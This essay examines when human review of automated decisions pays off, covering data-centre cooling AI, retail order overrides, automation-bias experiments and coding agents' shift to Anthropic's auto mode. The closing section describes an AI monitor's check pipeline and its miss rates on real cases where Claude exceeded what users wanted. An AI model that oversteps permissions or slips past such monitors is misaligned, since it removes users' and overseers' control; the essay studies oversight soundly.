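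The rise from 12% to 30% is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to the growing amount of data, but they do not say whether they adjusted for the weather, which greatly affects the cost of cooling. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water.

Later experiments had a stronger design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a company that supplies building management systems. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score, here based on energy use. The two test sites were a university cooling plant and a plant serving a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

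The learned system and Trane's existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, while keeping occupants just as comfortable. Trane had already tuned its controller before the tests, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

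Savings again grew during the experiment, which Luo and colleagues suggested could be due to more data, software fixes made along the way, or autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The same factors could explain the growth in savings over Google's nine months. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the tests as good evidence from two sites but not as proof of a lasting, widespread rollout.

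### Writing down what the operators knew

The system had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the range allowed for a chiller's temperature. It could always obey these by discarding forbidden actions before choosing. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supply. The system had to predict these readings, so it could break a limit if a prediction was wrong.

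Facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. They had never needed to, because they had been there to judge. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted, leaving the system with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the old controller broke them too. The researchers and Trane corrected these rules during the experiments, which took a lot of time.

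When the system found no permitted action, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the plant automatically went back to the old controller. Either company could also switch the system off by hand, after which only a person at Trane could switch it on again.

Human review could also have blocked one of the system's discoveries. The limit for the main water supply was 45°F, but the sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply. The system learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. A reviewer might well have rejected a setting above the limit. However, the setting was correct only if the main sensor was the accurate one. If that sensor read too low, the water would have been too warm even though the readings met the limit.

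The experiments also support Gwern's claim that systems learn more by acting. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data as the new one, but it nearly always did the same things in the same conditions, so a model trained on its records tended to ignore the effect of the actions. Luo and colleagues got better results by training only on data from the periods when their own system was in control. It tried promising but uncertain actions in about 5% of its decisions.

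*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that adjusted fans and water valves on the server floor every 30 seconds. One model was trained on three hours of deliberate random variation within safe ranges, and another on a week of ordinary records from a controller that never experimented. The first model's cooling cost about 7% less, but only in periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The raw average costs were almost equal, and each model had control for only about a day. Still, the three hours of trials did at least as well as the week of ordinary records. People set the safe ranges, but they could not have approved each trial at that speed.

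### Where operators still say no

Several features of Google's cooling plants made it reasonable to stop reviewing each action. Meters and thermometers showed within hours whether the system was saving energy and keeping the servers cool. Most settings were also reversible, so if a pump ran too slowly, the controller could speed it up in the next cycle, whereas Knight Capital could not take back its trades. Where frequent changes could do lasting harm, engineers added rules, such as a limit in the Trane experiments that stopped chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The safe range for each setting was also largely known, so a fixed check could enforce it.

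Even so, most data centre operators are reluctant to follow Google. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in spring 2026, 71% of operators would trust a suitably trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it change settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. The Uptime Institute advises and certifies data centres. Its respondents were describing what they would allow, which may differ from what their sites do.

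The cost of outages is a plausible reason for the caution. Among 77 operators who estimated the cost of their worst recent outage, 71% put it at $100,000 or more, so a small chance of failure could outweigh the savings on electricity. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists other objections, including loss of control and unclear accountability. He thinks advice alone cannot save as much energy as full automation but can help operators gain confidence in the software. An advisory period may therefore be a step towards direct control, as it was at Google. The software company Vigilent, which has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage, though it has an interest in saying so.

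The right to take back control is also less useful if staff forget how the plant works. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises concerns about how AI tools will affect staff performance as the tools become more involved in operational decisions. Google's system could return to automatic rules without anyone running the plant by hand, but someone still had to recognise problems that the automatic checks missed.

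In newer data centres built for AI, people have even less time to review recommendations. Thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but conventional controllers take three to five minutes to respond because they wait for the coolant to warm up. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control systems, says its software responds in under 10 seconds by monitoring the chips' power use and sending new setpoints directly to the cooling equipment. In Phaidra's own tests, the software cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled data centres.

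Phaidra also sells software that has no control over the plant. Salivio's *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (October 2026) reported that the operator Aligned was installing it across its data centres as a "read-only" system to spot early faults, help trace their causes and answer staff questions. A technician still has to repair a worn pump, so giving this software access to the controls would save much less labour than automating setpoints does.

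## Ordering stock for shops

Google stopped vetting its cooling software's recommendations within about two years. Retailers and manufacturers have used software to propose stock orders for much longer, but many still let staff change the proposals. Researchers have measured how these changes affect accuracy and profit, and their results can show whether human review is worth its cost.

### From past sales to an order

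The software starts with a forecast of how much of each product customers will buy. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, found that companies usually relied on simple methods that look only at a product's past sales. One common method, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average:

```
new forecast = a × latest sales + (1 − a) × previous forecast
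```

If a is 0.2, the previous forecast was 100 jars and the shop sold 150, the new forecast is 110. The formula avoids overreacting to one unusual week, but it cannot anticipate next week's price cut. A second formula turns the forecast into an order:

```
proposed order = forecast sales until the delivery after next
                 + reserve stock
                 − stock in the shop or already on its way
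```

People can change either the forecast or the proposed order. Demand planners, who mostly work at manufacturers and head offices, change the forecast, often in a regular meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales, production and logistics. These changes draw on information about promotions, the weather and customers' plans. Shop managers usually see only the proposed order and can change its size or timing.

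### Which forecast changes help

The forecasting researchers Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin examined more than 60,000 forecasts from a food company, a drugs company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. For each, they compared the software's forecast, the planners' final figure and actual sales. Planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts, while those at the retailer changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another.

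At the manufacturers, the changes helped a little, reducing the average error by 3.6 percentage points, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The error is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, probably because planners made them only when they had good information. Small changes made little difference or reduced accuracy.

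Planners were also much better at lowering forecasts than raising them. More than a third of the manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction, such as one from 600 to 650 when sales were 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If the manufacturers had banned increases but kept reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. That calculation uses hindsight, and a firm that banned all increases would run short of stock during its promotions.

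The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would make running out unlikely, which is naturally higher than expected sales. Their increases to the forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%. This measure of accuracy understated the value of their work, though they had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

Later research was less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, although large reductions to forecasts still improved accuracy.

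### What overrides did to profit

Better accuracy does not necessarily mean more profit, since an error on a cheap, slow-selling product costs little. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured profit directly at an American car parts chain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The chain's software recommended removing products that sold too poorly in a particular shop to deserve their shelf space. The merchants, head-office staff who choose what the shops stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

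The experiment lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. For each product in the main analysis, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of shops, chosen at random, whatever the merchant had decided, and followed the merchant in the rest. Overrides reduced profit by an average of 5.77%. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since in most of the researchers' additional checks the result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference up to one time in ten.

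Merchants' overrides of the software lowered profit on established and declining products but raised it by more than 23% on products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software has no sales history for new parts, but merchants can ask the manufacturers, which already supply the same parts to car dealers for warranty repairs. Overrides lowered profit overall because most car parts are not new.

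Five years later, a second experiment at a car-parts chain gave the opposite average result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared products whose forecasts merchants could change with products that the software handled alone. Allowing changes raised profit by 4.92%.

One likely reason is that merchants vetoed the final recommendation in the first experiment but changed the forecast in the second. The software then used the changed forecast to decide how much stock to hold, so merchants could contribute their knowledge of demand without also having to judge the cost of storage.

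A change to a forecast adds the merchant's own errors as well as the merchant's knowledge, and Kesavan and colleagues separated the two:

```
new error variance = software's error variance
                     + variance of the changes
                     + 2 × covariance of the changes with the software's errors
```

Variance measures how widely a quantity is scattered. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. In this experiment the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term removed 4,130, so the total fell by about 1,770. If the merchants had guessed at random, the covariance would have been about zero and the changes would have made the forecasts worse on average.

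Merchants' changes again improved accuracy mainly for new products, where they cut the average squared error by about 60%. The error barely changed for established products, although merchants had adjusted the forecasts for roughly 80% of them.

Another study of a car-parts retailer, FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, reports that managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the software when they probably should not have, which leaves about 10% in which the override was useful. In about another 10%, they failed to intervene when they might have improved the result. If the mistaken overrides all replaced sound recommendations, the managers corrected about half of the bad recommendations and rejected nearly half of the good ones.

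Some of the mistakes came from outside pressure. When managers overrode the software for shops the company owned, they stocked less than it recommended only 7% of the time. For shops with independent owners, who worried more about cash and suspected the software was a sales ploy, they did so 37% of the time. Managers were probably turning away products that would have sold.

### What the shop managers knew

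Overriding a recommended order can make sense in the shop even if it looks like a mistake to head office. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues studied 19,417 combinations of product and shop across five supermarkets and found that managers regularly moved orders from the busiest days to earlier, quieter ones.

The software proposed orders as late as possible to minimise the cost of holding stock. It ignored the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which staff have less time for on a busy Saturday. It also ignored that an early delivery makes empty shelves less likely. How often managers moved an order depended on details such as how much shelf space the product had and how large a case was compared with the product's daily sales.

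The researchers then used the managers' changes to write a rule for adjusting the orders automatically. The rule spread the work more evenly than the managers did while keeping about the same amount of stock. Such a rule replaces human review with an automated check. Esade's *Reducing stress in the supply chain by ‘peak-shaving’ orders* describes a similar, later result for transport, a proof that bringing orders forward from busy periods is the best policy in the researchers' model.

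Some of the changes shop managers make do not reflect such knowledge. In research presented at the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022), managers delayed orders that the software recommended, placed orders when it recommended none, and increased the quantities it recommended. A manager who has to face customers when a shelf is empty, but does not pay for the stockroom, has a reason to order too much.

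### Why people change so much

Behavioural researchers Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes. A planner who sees the software miss badly every month has many chances to develop this aversion, which is the opposite of automation bias.

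In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. How much they could modify it mattered little. A firm may therefore do better by allowing small changes than by insisting that staff accept every forecast, because staff who can't make changes may ignore the software altogether. This slows full automation, since staff accept the system partly because they can intervene.

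Planners change forecasts for reasons other than aversion. Fildes and Goodwin thought some made tiny changes to show they were still doing their job. Planners also became too confident because they found explanations for random movements in sales. At the drugs company, 17 review meetings a month took up about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told the researchers that people in such meetings changed more of the forecasts presented early and accepted the later ones as they tired. The same meeting could therefore include both needless changes and approvals given with little scrutiny.

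Overload had a different effect at the fashion chain Zara, where software recommended sale prices. When managers had too many recommendations to check, most became more likely to override the software, according to a summary of Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* in IESE Insight, a business school publication. Zara then gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, and those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more.

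Few firms can tell whether their staff's changes are worthwhile. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did this effectively. At the car-parts chain in the first experiment, the high override rate mostly reflected merchants keeping products that lost money. Without good records, a firm can mistake such a rate for proof that the software needs close supervision.

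### Reviewing only the exceptions

Firms with enough products cannot review every forecast. In 2004 and 2005, the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If they had shared the work equally and done nothing else for 40 hours, they would have had about 22 seconds for each forecast. They left roughly nine in ten unchanged.

Planners have continued to change computer forecasts since then. Rekik et al. (2017) called human adjustment of suggested order quantities the norm in industry, and Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, wrote that changes to computer forecasts "remain very common". Pricing is more automated at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers monitor them and can step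 in. Their field experiments found that these interventions could reduce profit. None of these studies measures how many orders go out without anyone looking at them, because a planner who accepts a forecast may have checked it first.

The 2025 experiment provides the best evidence on where review is worthwhile. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products into groups by the previous year's gross margin and calculated each group's share of the total gain from merchants' changes.

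| Products reviewed, highest margin first | Share of the gain from reviewing all products |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 66% |
| Top 20% | 97% |
| Top 30% | 107% |
| All | 100% |

Reviewing the top 30% would have earned more than reviewing everything, because merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. The 30% cut-off was chosen in hindsight from one chain's results, so another firm would have to find its own. But the pattern fits the decision rule for review, since an error on a high-margin product costs more and checking the product takes about the same time.

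How a firm chooses its exceptions matters as much as how many it reviews. It can choose them by margin or newness, which are known before anyone makes a forecast. Planning software often highlights products with a large recent error instead, and Fildes and Goodwin list such errors among the things that prompt planners to make changes. But a large error may be a one-off random event, so these alerts can lead planners to make needless corrections. The alerts also miss a new part whose manufacturer has just told the merchant that dealers are buying it quickly.

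Fixed limits can catch absurd results outside the reviewed group. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Minimum and maximum prices would have stopped both. A limit can just as easily block an order for ten times the usual quantity, but an order that is 15% too large will pass, and the shop will discover the error when the stock fails to sell.

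People who handle only the exceptions also become less familiar with ordinary products. Van Donselaar and colleagues could write their rule only because managers had changed thousands of routine orders, which revealed a cost that the software ignored. A supermarket that had sent all routine orders straight to its suppliers from the start would have had no such record. A supermarket that automates these orders could still keep a record by letting managers change a random sample of them and comparing the results with the rest, much as the car-parts chains did in their experiments.

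## Experiments on people who check machine advice

The car-parts retailers could judge an override only by its later effect on profit. Experimenters can plant errors and directly measure how often people catch them. Psychologists did this with flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers have since done it with mammograms, brain scans and the work of AI agents.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

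Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, a task that needed constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

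Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Students could therefore check an instruction by looking at another part of the same screen.

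The design separates the two kinds of error in automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
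|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Skitka did not report how the unaided students did on the events in the third row, but the totals imply that they got nearly all of them right. For events without a prompt, the researchers counted any button press as correct because they wanted to know only whether the student had noticed the event.

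With the aid, students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% without it. They also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, since the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

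Aviation Today (2000) said the gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because its correct prompts helped them more than its errors hurt them. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have lost this advantage once it failed on about one event in five.

The aid alone was right on 88 events, and the students who used it averaged 88.7, so their review added almost nothing. If they had handled the 12 faulty events as well as the unaided students did, they would have averaged about 95.

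Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such results in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working, but the review traced both to attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one, as the joystick did. Trust affects how people divide their attention, and because the machine is usually right, skipping a check rarely has consequences that teach them to be more careful. A reviewer with nothing else to do should perform better, but firms often buy planning tools so that their staff can do other work.

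### Rare errors

Reviewers get less practice at finding errors when a machine makes fewer of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested the effect of rarity in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by asking people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

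Several things seem to cause these misses. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people answer faster when targets are rare, and can fix many of the resulting mistakes if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Misses of clearly visible targets may be almost random, and if so, *Errors in visual search* suggests that little except spending more time will reduce them.

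Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They spread the images over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in a single session.

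In normal work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in the session where half the images showed one. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. Besides the rarity of cancer, the settings differed in that the radiologists knew the session was a study. However, Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder with patients they believe are real.

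Very rare targets are even harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

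If people who review planning tools behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as the tools improve. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and half are bad. A reviewer who catches 88% of the bad ones, like the radiologists in the later session, lets 60 through. If only 1% are bad and the reviewer catches 70% of them, three get through. The better tool is still much safer, but a firm that had measured its reviewer's catch rate on a test full of mistakes would have expected only one or two errors to get through.

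That overestimate could also change whether the firm keeps the reviewer. Suppose 0.6% of recommendations are wrong, with the same $1,000 loss per error and $5 cost of review. Review then saves $5.28 per recommendation at the test's catch rate of 88%, but only $4.20 at 70%, which is less than it costs.

In these studies, people looked for objects in pictures, so applying the results to written plans is an inference. A reviewer of stock orders can compare a quantity with last week's, and a wrong quantity may stand out more than a faint shadow on a mammogram. But a plan that rests on a mistaken assumption may contain nothing that looks unusual.

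### Professionals with AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

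| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Three in ten suggestions in this part of the study were wrong, so the rarity of wrong suggestions cannot explain the result.

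Experience offered more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only seven with them. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions, though with only 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on them.

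Language models can change what doctors recommend without measurably changing how they read an image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in 2026, residents (doctors in specialist training) used a language model's risk estimates while rating breast images and recommending what to do next. Wrong estimates had no statistically significant effect on their ratings but clearly worsened their recommendations. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Residents recommended the right management despite a wrong rating in 4.3% of evaluations.

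A hospital that measured review by auditing only the ratings would conclude that its residents were resisting bad advice, even though patients had received the wrong care.

People also follow a language model on questions it usually gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that answers questions itself when it is confident and sends the rest to people. On 122 of these harder questions, the model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's two best answers made them much more accurate on the 46, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

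Radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand reached a similar conclusion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They wrote that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that a doctor and an AI would each catch the other's errors.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested that hope more broadly in a 2024 meta-analysis of many experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what reviewers do. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The car-parts merchants fit this pattern, since they improved forecasts for new products, which they knew more about than the software.

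The result for more accurate AI matches what happened in advanced chess. The risk of a very large loss can still justify keeping a reviewer, but research on rare targets gives little reason to expect reviewers to notice the error that causes such a loss.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling people to check machine advice does little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and telling students during training that they must verify the instructions did not significantly reduce errors. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. This is a useful reduction for a short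 lesson, but the lesson did not reduce omission errors.

A second person did not help either, even though both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the same screen. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they may have been as distracted as the pilots. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for using two searchers in visual search and notes that it may be too expensive in practice. Having two people check everything separately doubles the staff time.

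Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may only be because careful pilots feel more accountable. Ben Green's study of oversight policies raises a related doubt about laws that require a person to review an algorithm's decisions.

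Pilots in the same study also remembered seeing indications that had never appeared. A firm therefore cannot rely on its staff's own accounts of whether they check recommendations.

Better explanations can help people check machine advice faster without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With a standard display that listed every step the agent had taken, participants missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A firm could sensibly use such a display to cut the cost of review, but its reviewers' confidence would be a poor guide to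 how many errors they catch.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, so that it cannot influence their first judgement. This takes time, because each person does the whole task without the machine's help. A version that takes less staff time is possible in breast screening where two radiologists already read every image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains that an AI can replace one of them and read the images independently, which saves that radiologist's time while the other works as before.

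An AI can also sort images by how likely they are to show cancer and give radiologists a list of the high-risk ones, much as retailers review only their most valuable products. Cancers should be easier to find in that list because they are more common there, though this may also shift the radiologists' threshold for raising a concern without their noticing. Cancers would be even rarer in the low-risk list than they were before sorting, so a hospital that still had people read that list should expect them to miss a larger share.

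Planted errors have the best evidence. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms.

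Becker and colleagues tested a variation with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Some students saw a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, while others saw 50, all with a T, scattered through the task. In both cases, the computer told them afterwards whether a T had been there. Both groups found more of the real targets with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

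This lengthened the task by more than a quarter. The students had to search 50 displays on top of the usual 250, with three seconds of feedback after each extra one. They also took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to decide that a real display had no target. Airports already do something similar, projecting images of guns or explosives into travellers' bags on the screen and telling screeners when they have spotted one.

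In later experiments in the same paper, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter they contained more often. The benefit seemed to come from making that letter feel more common, rather than from the feedback. A delivery company that plants routes under low bridges would therefore make its dispatchers better at noticing low bridges, but perhaps not flooded streets. Planted errors suit software whose typical mistakes are already known, but those are also the mistakes a firm could most easily catch with an automatic rule.

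### When the work is the reviewer's own

In most of these experiments, mistakes had little consequence for the participants. Someone reviewing a machine's work on their own project knows what the project is for and has to live with the result, so they might check it more carefully.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivation, which an owner may have plenty of, and from false feedback, which an employer's staff would soon stop believing. The study by Evans and colleagues is the best evidence that high stakes do not solve the problem, because radiologists who thought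 they were screening real patients still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

The size of the effects is harder to generalize to real work. Dratsch and colleagues gave participants ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 30% of the rest wrong, in a session where no patient could come to harm. A radiologist who uses a product for months will learn how it tends to behave, and may trust it more or less than the participants did. Real reviewers also work for much longer than an experiment lasts. A dispatcher might approve routes for years, whereas the students in the flight simulator had a break after four flights.

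*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to everyday work with AI agents, and found that people can fail at review even when they work hard at it. Its 36 participants supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Some misread the evidence they did produce. Visible failures could prompt them to look more closely, but this did not always last.

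They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. Owning the project would give such a person a stronger reason to check, but they still would not know which test they had forgotten to run.

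## Coding assistants, from suggestion to automatic approval

In about five years, coding assistants went from suggesting text to running commands that no person has approved. Their makers have published much more about human review than Google did for its cooling plants, including how often people refuse commands and how many dangerous ones they approve.

In 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of a coding assistant called Copilot. As a programmer typed, Copilot displayed a possible next line or function in grey, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing to dismiss it. Copilot was about as simple as a planning tool can be. An accepted suggestion did nothing until the programmer ran the program.

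Coding agents carry out the steps of a task themselves. If a programmer asks Anthropic's agent Claude Code to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the test and tries again if it still fails. Under its original settings, Claude Code showed an approval prompt before each file change and command. Most steps depended on the one before, so work stopped until the programmer answered.

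Programmers who tired of the prompts could write rules that let certain commands through, or switch the prompts off with an option whose name describes this as dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an intermediate option, auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead of the programmer. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

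OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its agent Codex the following month. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans, while administrators at larger companies got more time to consider the change. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans a week later.

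Users can still switch back to prompts, but Vonk (2026) observed in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Vonk, a developer, had chosen auto mode himself in June.

| Arrangement | What the software does | Who checks before execution |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | Displays code | The programmer, who accepts the code and then runs it |
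| Agent with approval prompts | Proposes file changes and commands | The programmer, one action at a time |
| Agent with prompts switched off | Runs everything it proposes | Nobody |
| Auto mode and Auto-review, 2026 | Runs routine actions and submits riskier ones for a check | A second AI model, with the programmer as a fallback |

### How an automated check replaces the prompt

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first version handled each proposed action roughly like this:

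```
if it only reads or searches, or a narrow user rule allows it:
    run it
else if it edits a file inside the project:
    run it
else if a quick check finds no danger:
    run it
else if a slower check clears it:
    run it
else:
    block it, give the agent the reason,
    and let the agent look for a safer way
```

Most actions never reach the AI check, including reading files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, which programmers can undo because they keep earlier versions. Auto mode ignores very broad user rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because an agent could put almost any command inside such a program.

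The quick check answers only yes or no and is instructed to block an action when in doubt. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, it would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. The slower check reasons through whatever the quick one flags. It reduced the wrong blocks to 0.4%, but it also allowed some actions that the quick check had been right to stop. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

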